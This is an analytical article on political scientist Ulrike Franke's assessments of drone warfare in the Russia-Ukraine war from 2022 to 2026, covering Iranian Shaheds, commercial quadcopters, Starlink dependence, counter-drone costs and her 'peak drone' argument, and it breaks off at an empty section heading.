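# Ulrike Franke on drones and AI in the Russia-Ukraine war

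## Franke's work and the first year of the war, 2022

Ulrike Franke is a political scientist who works on military technology and European defence. She is a senior policy fellow in the Paris office of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a European think tank. Her Oxford doctorate was on the use of drones by Western armed forces (ECFR, *Ulrike Franke*). She joined New College in 2012 (Lofthouse, 2025, *War of the Drones*), ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought drone warfare to a mass audience. She also teaches at Sciences Po Paris and co-hosts *Sicherheitshalber*, a German-language podcast on security and defence.

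### Kinds of drone, and the "first drone war"

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, controlled by a remote operator or by software. Drones otherwise have little in common. In *Drones in Ukraine and beyond*, an ECFR explainer from August 2023, Franke wrote that those in Ukraine ranged from the Black Hornet, which is 12 centimetres across, to aircraft with wingspans of more than 15 metres.

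Quadcopters, which have four rotors and mostly come from the Chinese civilian manufacturer DJI, are among the most common drones. The pilot watches the camera feed from a few kilometres away and flies the drone back if it survives. Small commercial drones generally cost up to about €2,000, and an artillery shell can cost more than twice that, according to ECFR's *Tecnologías emergentes en la guerra de Rusia contra Ucrania*, a repost under a Spanish title of Franke and Jenny Söderström's 2023 English paper. FPV (first-person-view) drones are cheaper still. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the camera and steers the explosives into the target, so most of these drones do not come back. A radio-controlled one can cost as little as $350, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

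A loitering munition is also single-use, but it can wait over an area until its operator finds a target. One Russian model, the Lancet X-51, reaches roughly 200 kilometres and costs about $68,000. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is closer to a conventional aircraft. It costs millions, carries missiles and returns to base. Long-range drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 can fly more than a thousand kilometres to a fixed point and explode there.

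Analysts classify drones in different ways. CNAS, a Washington think tank, uses three groups (military, commercial and kamikaze). These are convenient, but they mix up where a drone comes from with what happens to it, so a hobbyist's racing drone fitted with a warhead is both commercial and kamikaze.

Franke rejects the label "the first drone war" because drones had mattered in earlier wars, and both sides had flown them. Her explainer goes back to the Austrian attack on Venice with exploding balloons in 1849, then through Vietnam, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq to the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. She does call the quantity of drones in Ukraine a "step change", citing an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that Ukraine was losing 10,000 a month. Air defences had also largely neutralised crewed aircraft, so drones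 took on work that pilots would otherwise have done. Her objection to the label is narrower than it sounds, because the figures she cites rather support the commentators who wrote of the first *full-scale* drone war.

### The first months

The TB2 was the first drone of this war to become famous. Ukrainian crews used it against the 64-kilometre column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv, a Ukrainian soldier wrote a viral song about the drone, and supporters abroad crowdfunded to buy more. The ECFR paper also reports that TB2s lured Russian fighters into the range of ground-based missiles and located ships for Ukraine's Neptune anti-ship missile. One TB2 may have distracted the defences of the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, while the missiles that sank it approached. The TB2 lost its prominence once Russian jammers and layered air defences made it much less effective,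 according to Turkish Minute.

Franke and Söderström, though, argue that the convoy failed "largely" because roving operators with much smaller drones, working with special forces, ambushed it. Aerorozvidka, a group of technically minded volunteers, began flying reconnaissance for the Ukrainian military after Russia's first invasion in 2014. The group built its own eight-rotor drone, the R18, and Ukrainian forces used multirotor drones of this kind to drop modified grenades, often Soviet-era ones, onto Russian equipment. Franke and Söderström probably give the drone operators too much credit. The column had also run short of fuel, had few roads to use and came under artillery fire, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the drones from these other factors.

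Russia's performance was the bigger surprise. Its chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, had said in 2017 that combat was "unthinkable without drones". Yet Russia went to war with only about 2,000 of them, the analyst Sam Bendett estimated, and soon needed more from Iran. It had only a low double-digit number of Orions, missile-carrying drones comparable to the TB2.

Russia did have the Orlan-10, a fixed-wing surveillance drone that circles over Ukrainian positions, finds a target and relays its location to an artillery battery, which fires. Franke and Söderström put the time from detection to response at as little as three minutes; without a drone overhead, the same cycle could take about half an hour. A howitzer crew that needs five minutes to pack up after firing would have time to escape without a drone overhead, but could be hit before leaving if one were there. Russian units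 also sent Orlans out as bait. When a Ukrainian air defence battery revealed its position by engaging one, the Russians could jam the battery and then strike it. The Orlan's weakness was supply. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drones on the Front Line for Ukraine's Counteroffensive* called the drone a key means of finding targets for Russian guns, but counted 186 losses across all models and described wreckage with plastic water bottles among the parts.

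### Iran's drones

On 11 July 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced that Iran was preparing to send Russia "up to several hundred" drones. Franke did not believe the number, saying that "Iran will certainly not be able to deliver hundreds of these systems" and that, as far as she knew, it did not have hundreds of drones "lying around". ECFR used the first remark as the title of a page that collects her media appearances, which also includes the second.

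Franke was wrong about how many drones Iran sent. A United States Institute of Peace timeline lists a single exchange in August that covered 160 aircraft, 100 of them Shahed-136s. By December, Ukrainian military intelligence put the total at 1,700. The US Defense Intelligence Agency was much more cautious, but its July 2023 estimate of at least 400 was still in the hundreds.

Franke's scepticism was reasonable if by "these systems" she meant the Shahed-129 and Shahed-191, the larger drones shown in the satellite pictures that Washington released that summer. These carry missiles and return to base. Worldcrunch's *Inside Putin's Deal For Iranian Drones* also doubted that Iran could quickly deliver hundreds of them, and expected the deal to include kamikaze drones, which are cheaper and easier to build. On this reading, Franke was mistaken about which drones the deal covered. Her remark about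 hundreds of drones lying around is harder to defend this way.

The Shahed-136 is a simple weapon. Its crew enter the target's coordinates before launch, and according to DW's *Russia steps up use of kamikaze drones in Ukraine* (2023), nobody can change the target once the drone is in the air. The drone is 3.5 metres long, carries about 50 kilograms of explosives and flies at up to 200 kilometres an hour, driven by a petrol engine and a rear propeller. Its maker claims a range of 2,000 kilometres, and even if the true range is shorter, Russia can reach every Ukrainian city with it. DW gave the price as about $20,000, while the Kyiv Independent's 2026 analysis gave at least $35,000 for the most basic models.

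There is a small dispute over what to call the Shahed. Franke and Söderström use "loitering munition", as did the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's gambit to exhaust Ukraine's air defense with Iranian kamikaze drones*, which called the term more accurate than "kamikaze drone". But a Shahed flying to preset coordinates does not loiter or search for a target, and no operator chooses one for it, so it is more like a slow, cheap cruise missile. This supports the term "one-way attack" drone, which British Defence Intelligence (2025) and CTC Sentinel (2025), a West Point journal on terrorism, both use. The distinction has since blurred a little. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, relayed a Russian military blogger's report that crews could now pilot some of these drones in real time.

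### What Russia wanted from them

The first Shaheds hit Ukrainian troops near Kharkiv in late August 2022. By autumn Russia was using them against cities, and on 17 October it launched 28 at Kyiv, killing four civilians. Franke's best-known comments seem to date from these weeks. ECFR's *Ulrike Franke talks about combat drones and other AI weapon systems*, another list of media appearances, gives no dates, but its entries fit the attacks on Kyiv. In one she described the message to Ukrainians as "You are not safe anywhere". Another entry mentions her explanation of "the three goals" of the attacks but does not list them.

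The 2023 paper gives three purposes, quite likely the same ones. Russia used the drones to terrorise the population and to destroy civilian infrastructure; one strike on power stations near Odesa in December 2022 cut off electricity for 1.5 million people. It also sent them in barrages with missiles to use up Ukraine's air defences, hoping to eventually regain control of the air.

The drones could serve the third purpose, exhausting Ukraine's air defences, even when they were shot down, as most soon were. Ukraine claimed 13 of the 28 on 17 October and all 16 on 29 December. DW concluded that the Shahed stood no chance against modern air defence, while Franke, in one of the undated remarks, called the drones relatively hard to detect and relatively difficult to shoot down. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, took a middle position in RUSI's *What are kamikaze drones and why is Russia using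 them in Ukraine?* (2022). He considered them hard to intercept consistently, but slow enough that defenders always have a chance, and unable to "turn the tide of the war". The interception rate does not show how well the drones exhausted the defences, however. A drone that costs $20,000 and draws a missile worth several times as much has partly achieved that purpose even if it is hit, and the battery that fired the missile is not at the front.

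In 2023, Franke and Söderström described the air war as a "Somme in the sky", a stalemate in which neither side could fly deep into the other's airspace. They warned that masses of cheap drones might break the stalemate by emptying Ukraine's stocks. Three years later that had not happened. Russia launched 1,567 drones on 13 and 14 May 2026, and the Ukrainian Air Force reported stopping 94 per cent of them, about 30 per cent of the total with cheap interceptor drones.

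### Less use, and less success?

The same paper concluded that, overall, Russia had used drones "less extensively and with less success than Ukraine". Good evidence supports this for the small drones used over the front in 2022. An expert interviewed by DW said that Russian forces had been "very much behind" at the start, and Ukraine's volunteers had an eight-year lead in turning hobby drones into weapons.

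The claim that Russia had "less success" is less convincing for the other classes of drone. CNAS found that Ukraine had tried to match Russia's purpose-built military drones in quantity and quality but had not fully succeeded, while Russia quickly copied Ukraine's commercial and do-it-yourself drones. Russia was clearly ahead in long-range strikes because it had bought a finished weapon from Iran, while Ukraine was developing its own from scratch. Franke and Söderström themselves describe the Shahed barrages and the three-minute artillery loop at length, and both are hard to reconcile with the claim.

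The gap at the front also narrowed later. In 2025 ISW's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* credited Russian drones with hitting targets in the near rear in ways that helped Russian offensives, something neither side had managed before. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told the Kyiv Independent in 2026 that Russia had closed the gap for a while in 2025, though he did not think it had ever surpassed Ukraine. In April 2026 a senior Ukrainian official, Pavlo Palisa, said that Ukraine was now using 30 per cent more strike drones at the front than Russia. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine outpaces Russia in drone war* (2026), he considered this a significant change from earlier phases, which suggests that Russia had at some point stopped using drones "less extensively" than Ukraine.

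### From 6,000 drones to 6,000 a month

In October 2022, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) wrote that it was unclear whether Russia could build drones at scale under sanctions. By early 2023, there were reports of a planned Russian factory that would make about 6,000 Iranian-model drones. Franke and Söderström cited American press reports that Russia aimed to reach that number by summer 2025. Russian-made copies were already turning up in Ukraine in July 2023.

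Russia does not publish its drone output, so launches have to serve as a proxy. In October 2024 it launched more than 2,000 strike drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia launches record 188 drones against Ukraine overnight, Air Force says*. In July 2025, the summer of the supposed deadline, it launched just under 6,300. The July figure comes from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish a monthly monitor of the air war.

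The comparison needs correcting because many of those aircraft were not Shaheds. The foundation's monitor for September 2025 cites a Ukrainian Air Force estimate that only 50 to 60 per cent were, and that the rest were dummies, mostly of a type called Gerbera, which carry far less explosive and are meant to overload the defences. By that estimate, perhaps 2,800 to 3,400 of that month's 5,635 drones were Shaheds. At that pace Russia would fire the entire planned 6,000 in about two months.

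Forecasters who adjusted to this growth then overestimated it. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation warned in 2025 that Russia could reach 10,000 drone attacks a month that autumn and winter. Kyiv Dialogue counted 5,131 in December (*Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*), and had already guessed in *Vol. X* (2025) that the factories were missing their targets. The monthly number has since fluctuated without a clear trend. It was 6,583 in April 2026, according to Kyiv Dialogue, and 4,861 in July, when Russia fired far more missiles instead, as the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) noted.

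Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 Russian drones in November 2026, about 44 per cent of them jet-powered. The jet drones are faster than the propeller model and harder to intercept. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that in one week late that month Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jet drones and neutralised 91 per cent of the others. About 255 jet drones got past the defences, compared with roughly 70 other drones.

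By then Russia had also lost its lead in the number of long-range drones launched. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), which tallies Russian defence ministry reports, lists 15,800 Ukrainian drones shot down in November and more than 122,000 since January. The ministry has good reason to inflate these figures, and its count may include shorter-range drones. But even if only half of the November figure is real, Ukraine sent more drones at Russia that month than Russia sent at Ukraine.

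## 2023: civilian drones, large numbers and the first lessons for Europe

Franke published her two main texts on the early war about a month apart. The first, the August 2023 explainer, describes how drones were being used in Ukraine. The second, *Star Tech Enterprise*, is a long paper with Söderström that ECFR published on 5 September. It also covers satellites, cyberattacks and software, and discusses what European governments should learn from them.

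### Shop-bought drones at war

In the ECFR explainer, Franke called the large number of civilian drones the "most remarkable aspect" of drone use in this war. Many, possibly most, of the drones Ukrainian forces flew were designed for businesses or hobbyists. Soldiers could get them cheaply and in bulk, and learn to fly them quickly. The drones did not last long because they lacked the physical and electronic protection of military models. In *How companies go to war*, an undated essay in Engelsberg Ideas, Franke wrote that if the first two years of the war had an "iconic weapon", it was the DJI Mavic 3, which anyone can buy for a few thousand dollars.

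Franke was surprised by how long the reliance on civilian drones lasted. In March 2024, she told an inquiry by the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that she had expected the arms industry to take over after the first wave, but it had not. According to the transcript, *Implications of the war in Ukraine for UK defence* (2024), she had argued for years against calling drones revolutionary but was now "starting to change my mind on this a little".

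Ukrainian-made drones began to replace the imported quadcopters, but much of the production took place outside the established arms industry. According to *Ukraine's Drone Production*, an academic article, Ukraine at first relied heavily on Mavics that citizens had donated or bought abroad. When imports proved slow, costly or insufficient, a movement grew to make drones in Ukraine, and civilians did much of the work.

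Shortages of other weapons also help explain why Ukraine used so many drones. Franke told the Lords that an anti-tank missile works better than an FPV drone against a tank, but that Ukrainian troops often had only the drone. The number of drones in use is therefore a poor guide to how many an army with full stocks would choose to fly.

### Watching, filming and striking

Franke and Söderström's ECFR paper divides Ukraine's use of drones into three tasks, the first of which is surveillance. In the battle for Bakhmut, crews reportedly watched Russian positions constantly by sending up another drone whenever a battery ran low. A battalion commander compared it to "watching a nature movie". In one video, a drone follows a Russian soldier to the rest of his unit.

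Franke (2024), in *Transformation technologique et stratégique de la guerre*, explained that reconnaissance images from satellites and aircraft once went only to senior commanders, whereas infantry soldiers now have their own drones or can watch the feed from someone else's. She described the front as almost transparent, with neither side able to manoeuvre, except where jamming stops every drone from taking off. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe, speaking in the same session of the Lords inquiry, objected that the battlefield cannot be transparent if jamming is everywhere. He described pockets of time and space in which troops can see and communicate, and others in which they cannot. His view is close to Franke's, since she also made an exception for jamming.

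The second task is propaganda. Drone footage helped keep up foreign support and warned Russian recruits that they were not safe anywhere. Ukraine also urged Russian soldiers to surrender to drones, which would lead them to Ukrainian lines. Franke and Söderström thought the videos worked because they bring the viewer close to the fighting while keeping the deaths at a distance.

The third task is carrying out strikes and directing strikes by other weapons. Franke and Söderström thought that guiding artillery was often more important than striking directly, and Black told the Lords in 2024 that conventional weapons, especially artillery, still did most of the destruction. The videos are a little misleading because they mostly show drones doing the killing.

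### The drone and the shell

The paper makes the financial case for this with a sum based on the prices given earlier, which were up to about €2,000 for the drone and sometimes more than twice that for a shell. If a crew loses its drone but its directions save the gunners one shell, they are still at least €2,000 better off.

The sum leaves out the flights that achieve nothing. If only one drone in three gives the gunners useful directions before it is lost, each success costs €6,000 in drones and has to save two shells to break even. The sum also leaves out the pilots, who need training and whom the enemy hunts. Franke raised several of these points in her evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee. She said that crews sometimes lose a drone the moment it takes off, and that reports from Ukraine suggested few drones reached their targets, though this second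 point concerns attack drones more than spotters. Civilian models also broadcast their own position and the operator's unless someone alters the software. The EU's security research institute, EUISS (2024), judged that Ukraine's difficulty was no longer the quantity of drones but a shortage of trained pilots and higher-end systems, and the need to keep up with countermeasures.

Other omitted facts favour the drone. A quadcopter that survives ten flights costs a tenth as much per flight as one lost on its first, and Ukraine was struggling to get enough shells. Franke and Söderström's conclusion therefore probably holds for spotting, but it does not apply to FPV drones, which are meant to be lost. For those, an army needs to know how many it takes to destroy a target and what else could have destroyed it.

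### Ten thousand a month

The estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month came from a RUSI study of May 2023. In August, Yurii Shchyhol, the head of Ukraine's special communications service, announced a plan to produce and buy about 200,000 combat drones during the year. Franke and Söderström thought that Shchyhol probably meant kamikaze drones, while most of the losses were civilian models. The two figures therefore largely count different aircraft, and subtracting a year's losses at RUSI's rate (120,000) from the planned 200,000 is a poor guide to how many drones Ukraine would have left.

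Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, had six types of drone at the time. They had fewer than ten of several types and fewer than 100 of each of the others. That makes fewer than 600 drones, which would have lasted less than two days at Ukraine's rate of loss. The comparison is a bit unfair, since no German commander would have treated larger military drones as expendable, as Ukrainian crews did Mavics. Still, when Franke updated the count in June 2024, the Bundeswehr had only eight types, one of them with more than 100 aircraft.

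The Ukrainian numbers were out of date within months. Franke's 2025 ECFR article *Drones in Ukraine* traces the production target from one million for 2024 to two million that March, and to a claimed capacity of four million a year by October. Her figures for losses are hard to reconcile. She told the Lords in March 2024 that hundreds of thousands of small drones were being used and lost every month. Yet a target of one million a year is about 83,000 a month, and her French article, published three months later, still gave Ukraine's losses as 10,000. She was probably speaking loosely, and of both armies together.

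### Moscow and the Black Sea

By August 2023 drones had repeatedly hit Moscow, including its financial district. Kyiv had not officially accepted responsibility, and Franke left open whether the attackers were Ukrainian forces or sympathisers inside Russia. Nobody had died in the attacks, and the damage looked minimal. Franke read the attacks as a signal to the Russian government, population and businesses that the war could reach them, and as an embarrassment for an army that could not protect its capital. She added that the attacks could matter militarily later if they grew, because Russia might have to move air defences or specialists from the front to its cities.

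The attacks did grow, so much that her description of small damage and a political message now fits only the early phase. Her point about air defences was conditional, and the condition has been met many times over, but it is hard to tell from outside how much air defence Russia has moved away from the front.

Franke was more cautious about naval drones than events justified. The explainer described them as "beginning to play a role" and cited the attack on Russia's fleet at Sevastopol in autumn 2022 and the more recent strikes on a landing ship and a fuel tanker. In March 2024 she called them one of the war's big innovations, but thought their effect on morale was greater than their military importance. Black disagreed and considered the sea one of the areas where drones had been "most strategically decisive". Ukraine had destroyed some Russian ships and driven many others into port, which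 weakened the blockade of its grain exports. It had also removed much of the threat of a landing near Odesa, so troops guarding the coast could go east.

Black has the better argument, because these effects changed what Russia could do. But he gives the drones some credit that belongs to other weapons. Cruise missiles also hit ships in port, and missiles sank the *Moskva*, which he counts among the victories at sea.

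### What Europe was supposed to learn

*Star Tech Enterprise* draws four lessons: private companies matter more in war, technology lets individuals take part, quantity still counts, and armies gain more from integrating a technology well than from the technology itself. Franke and Söderström hedge these lessons because the war was still going on and information about it was incomplete. It was also mainly a land war, air defences had largely neutralised crewed aircraft, and both armies had a safe hinterland in which to build and repair equipment. Ukraine also had allies to supply it. Europeans could not count on any of these conditions in a war of their own, and new countermeasures might make drones less useful.

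Even so, the paper ends with the expectation that its broad lessons will hold "for both future conflicts and future technologies". That claim is too strong given the caveats, at least for the lesson about quantity, which depends a good deal on the kind of war.

### Starlink and dependence on one company

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the paper's main example of the first lesson. Just before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled the network of Viasat, another American satellite firm. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals, and on 26 February 2022 Musk replied that the service was active. More than 30,000 terminals arrived in the first 15 months. The terminals connect to satellites in low orbit, so troops can stream drone video to headquarters and correct artillery fire even where local networks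 are down. A Ukrainian company commander quoted in Franke's Engelsberg Ideas essay guessed that without Starlink his unit's effectiveness would fall by 60 per cent or more.

SpaceX could therefore affect operations by changing its terms. In October 2022 Musk asked the Pentagon to pay for the service, although SpaceX's figures showed that allied countries had already paid for about 85 per cent of the terminals and 30 per cent of the connection costs. He later withdrew the request. In February 2023, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard, SpaceX restricted Ukrainian forces' use of the service, saying it had never intended Starlink for offensive purposes. In July the *New York Times* reported that Ukraine had altered operations because of Musk's decisions about coverage.

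Accounts differ on the best-known case, Crimea. The University of Copenhagen's *Digital infrastructure reshapes the logic of war* (2025) reports that Musk switched off Starlink coverage there, while Franke wrote that he decided Starlink "would not cover Crimea", which could also mean that he refused to extend it. In both accounts, a businessman decided where an army could attack. Franke said that "no individual should have this power", in a remark that ECFR lists among her media appearances.

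She and Söderström recommend that European governments:

- bring commercial equipment and companies into military exercises, and build relationships with firms before a war;
- write contracts that do not leave them exposed to the whims of a chief executive;
- support European alternatives, such as the planned joint venture between the satellite operators Eutelsat and OneWeb.

Companies also have to decide whether to take sides in a war. Russia's aggression made that choice easy, but a later war might be between two countries where a firm does business, and Russia has already declared private satellites legitimate targets. Firms also cannot always control who uses their products. Both armies kept flying DJI's drones after the company suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, and by 2024 Russian forces seemed to have access to Starlink as well.

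Some of the paper's evidence for how well Ukraine worked with business came from unnamed company representatives, who had an interest in saying so because, as the paper acknowledges, Ukraine was a showcase for their products. But the argument about dependence does not rest on those interviews, and others have since made it independently. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, point out that technology firms, unlike traditional arms makers, keep control of their systems after delivery. They cite Delta, the battlefield map and command software that Ukraine developed for itself, as a way of regaining some control. But Delta only reduces dependence on outside software. It still needs a connection, and launching thousands of satellites to provide one would take a country at war much longer than writing a map application.

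### Donors, volunteers and public opinion

The second lesson concerns people outside the armed forces. Ukrainians reported Russian troop movements through apps and chatbots, and supporters abroad paid for drones and Starlink terminals. Amateur investigators identified soldiers from photographs. Russians raised money for quadcopters too. Franke and Söderström note that public involvement in war is old, citing the war bonds European governments sold in both world wars, but they think social media has increased it to a new level.

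So many campaigns raised money for Bayraktar TB2s that, according to Franke's French article, the Ukrainian forces seem at one point to have had too many. The manufacturer, Baykar, more than once donated the drones and suggested that donors send the money to humanitarian organisations instead.

The paper advises European governments to organise volunteers before a war starts, for example by steering would-be hackers into cyber defence. It also suggests collecting tips from civilians by chatbot, as Ukraine does. This is risky for the civilians, since an occupying army may well treat anyone who reports its positions as a spy.

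Franke and Söderström also worried that an engaged public, though mostly a good thing, can deepen polarisation, give opponents something to exploit, or put governments under pressure that hampers diplomacy. Franke repeated this almost word for word in the 2025 ECFR article. Neither text gives an example, so the worry is a plausible guess. Donors who have paid for weapons might, for instance, resist a compromise peace.

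### Mass, and what to do with it

Franke and Söderström argued against a long Western habit of buying fewer and better weapons. Ukraine was at times firing more artillery rounds in a month than all European manufacturers could produce in a year. Europeans were developing a large drone that, by one calculation, would cost around €200 million per aircraft. The price of one would buy 100,000 quadcopters at €2,000 each, enough to replace ten months of Ukrainian losses at the 2023 rate. The paper recommends buying more drones that armies can afford to lose and planning how to raise production quickly.

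The two kinds of drone do different jobs, and Franke was firmer about this in 2024. She told the Lords that nobody would fight over Taiwan with quadcopters, and that armies needed both quality and quantity. She later warned against stockpiling. Large numbers can also achieve only so much when both sides buy the same commercial drones. CNAS concluded that drones had given neither army a decisive edge, partly because commercial technology spreads quickly to the enemy. On that evidence, Europe needs large numbers of drones mainly to avoid falling behind.

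The fourth lesson, on integration, gets the least space. In its best example, Ukraine fired HIMARS, American-made precision rockets, at Russian radars and command posts, and TB2 crews then flew their drones through the gaps in the air defences. Starlink kept the units in contact. The paper's only recommendation is that armies should consider integration from the beginning of a weapon's development. That is sensible for a tank or a fighter jet, but it fits the paper's own evidence badly, because no army developed the Mavic or Starlink. Ukrainian troops got them ready-made and then worked out how to connect them to their guns, so the more useful skill was integrating equipment that nobody had designed for them. The proposal to include commercial systems in exercises, which appears under private companies, would do more to teach that skill.

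## 2024 to 2026: rapid obsolescence, Chinese parts and Europe's defences

By late 2024 Franke worried less about how many drones Europe owned than about how quickly drones become obsolete. She made this argument in a lecture at All Souls College, Oxford, on 26 November 2024, and in the ECFR article *Drones in Ukraine: Four lessons for the West*, published that winter, after mid-December. In his account of the lecture, Lofthouse mixes his own remarks with hers.

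### Stopping a drone, and what it costs

A defender first has to find the drone, by radar, by the sound of its motors or by its radio signal. There are then several ways to stop it:

- **Shooting.** A shotgun can bring down a small drone at close range. Bigger or higher ones take heavier guns or missiles.
- **Jamming.** A transmitter drowns out the pilot's radio link or the satellite signal that the drone navigates by. A drone that loses its pilot may hover, turn back or crash.
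- **Deception, or spoofing.** False navigation signals make the drone miscalculate its position and fly off course.
- **Nets and cages.** These catch the drone or set off its charge before it reaches the vehicle or trench underneath.
- **Interceptor drones.** A pilot flies one drone at another. According to The Insider, software may hold the aim over the last few hundred metres, and the pilot then rams the target, drops a net or sets off a charge.

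No single method works against every drone. Jamming a pilot's radio link does not stop a Shahed flying to preset coordinates, and a net does not protect against 50 kilograms of explosive. Defenders therefore need several methods at once, which is expensive.

Missiles are the most expensive part. Hajdari (2026) gives the price of a Patriot interceptor as $4 million, enough to buy more than 100 Shaheds even at $35,000 each. According to Johnson's *Building Europe's Drone Wall* (2025), the Sidewinder missiles that F-35 pilots fired at Russian drones over Poland in September 2025 cost more than €400,000 each, and some of the drones were decoys worth less than a Shahed. Using the aircraft's gun saves the price of a missile, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that fuelling a Eurofighter Typhoon for a three-hour patrol and maintaining it afterwards costs more than a Shahed.

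In posts from November 2025, Franke stressed how hard it is to calculate the cost or benefit of counter-drone measures, and recalled a seminar in which groups had to price an F-35 and arrived at vastly different numbers. Comparing the price of a missile with that of a drone also leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. A $4 million missile that saves a power station is worth the money, unless the air-defence battery then has no interceptors left for the next ballistic missile. For a country under nightly attack, running out of interceptors is probably a more serious problem than their price.

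Ukraine's interceptor drones ease both problems. One model, the Sting, costs about $2,300, so Ukraine could send 15 of them after a single Shahed and still spend slightly less than the Shahed cost Russia. The aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko told The Insider that Ukrainian air defence drones brought down 2,518 Russian drones in March 2025, only one of them a Shahed. In March 2026 they destroyed more than 33,000 drones of various types.

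### How each side adapts

Russia responded within four months of the first successful interceptors by raising the Shahed's speed from about 170 to more than 240 kilometres an hour, according to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site. The jet-powered models, which get past Ukraine's defences more often, came later.

In Oxford, Franke said that there are no silver bullets in this contest, "only a temporary advantage of days, at most weeks". That may be true of a new radio frequency, but the advantage from a new aircraft lasts longer. The three-to-six-month cycle in Kiorri (2026), *Drone tech evolves every 3-6 months, leaving Europe buying outpaced systems*, fits the Shahed better.

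Franke's main example of a drone becoming obsolete is the TB2, which she wrote no longer mattered by 2024, largely because of air defences. Because the aircraft is so expensive, its crews cannot accept the losses that an FPV team expects. The TB2 itself had not become any worse, however, and it would still be dangerous to an army without layered air defences.

Fibre-optic drones ran into a different problem, the rising price of their cable. The pilot controls the drone through a thin glass cable that unwinds from a spool as it flies, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia invested heavily in these drones, but the Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from around $300 to around $2,500.

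At the old price, adding the cable to a $350 FPV drone brought the total to $650. If jamming was the only thing that could go wrong, the cable was worth buying once jammers stopped nearly half of the radio-controlled drones. At the new price the total is $2,850, and jammers would have to stop about seven in eight. This calculation leaves out the pilot's time and the value of the target, which both strengthen the case for the cable. Even so, Russian units can no longer afford to use as many cable-guided drones as before, although nobody has found a way to jam them.

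### Is Ukraine "peak drone"?

Oxford advertised the lecture with the question of whether future wars would look like this one or whether the world was witnessing "peak drone". Franke wrote in the ECFR article that Ukraine "could also just be a peak moment for drone warfare", and listed four conditions that had favoured drones there: fighting on land, grounded air forces, freely available civilian drones and Ukraine's shortage of artillery ammunition.

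Without these conditions, an army might use fewer drones. Small civilian models cannot cover the distances of a war at sea, and they perform poorly in some weather. China makes nearly all of them and might not sell them to its opponents. A force with enough anti-tank missiles would not need to send an FPV drone after every tank. Better defences could also reduce the drones' value, as they already had in some parts of Ukraine.

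In the same article, Franke still advises Western forces to prepare for wars in which drones are everywhere. But she objects to the conclusion that small, cheap drones have beaten large, expensive ones, which she thinks could be "a dangerous miscalculation". She was blunter in *Drone wars are here*, a Forces News interview, where she said that Ukraine is in a way "already the last war". She gave the interview after Britain's Strategic Defence Review had promised £4 billion for drones and autonomous systems.

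Others have reached similar conclusions. Defence experts cited by Baker in *Drones haven't won the fight in Ukraine* describe the heavy use of drones as a workaround for weaknesses elsewhere, similar to a remark in ECFR's list of Franke's media appearances that the high numbers and losses point to "gaps in other areas". Fried (2025) doubts in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that aerial drones will stay dominant, because countermeasures are developing quickly.

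The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly points the other way. Justin Bronk's essay *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) attributes up to 70 per cent of casualties in some parts of the front to small drones, and the Kyiv Independent's 2026 analysis puts the figure at about 80 per cent across the whole battlefield. Production has also kept rising. Kiorri reports that Ukraine made 2.2 million drones in 2024 and 4.5 million in 2025, while the Atlantic Council, citing Bloomberg, puts annual output at around four million.

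Neither kind of figure refutes Franke. If an FPV drone kills a soldier whom a shell would otherwise have killed, the death still counts towards the 80 per cent. Her argument was about later wars, so a rising count in Ukraine does not contradict it.

Ukraine's gains in 2026 are harder to reconcile with her view. In April its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reported 35,203 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded, while the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState counted 141 square kilometres of new Russian gains, or about 250 casualties per square kilometre. Fedorov has a strong incentive to report a high figure, but the Russian advance had largely stalled.

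Medium-range drones also hit depots and command posts far behind the front. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had moved these from 60 to 80 kilometres back to 100 or 120. Ordinary artillery cannot reach that far, so a shortage of shells does not explain why Ukraine uses drones for this. But Putiata and Rob Lee attributed Ukraine's gains partly to Russian difficulties, including the loss of Starlink and a campaign to recruit students as drone operators, which reached only 16 per cent of its target in four months. Ukraine would lose some of its advantage against an enemy with good communications and enough pilots.

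Long-range attack drones evidently do not need Ukraine's special conditions to be effective. The 2026 war with Iran is a better test of this, because Iran's opponents had large air forces and the drones had to cover long distances. Iranian Shaheds still depleted American and Israeli stocks of interceptors and caused more than $1 billion in damage to US facilities in the Gulf. According to President Zelensky, more than 200 Ukrainian drone pilots had gone there to help by March.

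The question is still open for small drones. One test is whether Ukrainian units with plenty of shells and anti-tank missiles still prefer FPV drones and still inflict most of their casualties with drones. If so, drones are more than a substitute for those weapons. Another test is whether cheap interceptors and jammers reduce the share of FPV drones that reach a target, and keep it down after the pilots have adapted. Franke's point about war at sea, or against a China that withholds its drones, will be hard to test without such a war.

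### Stockpiles or production lines

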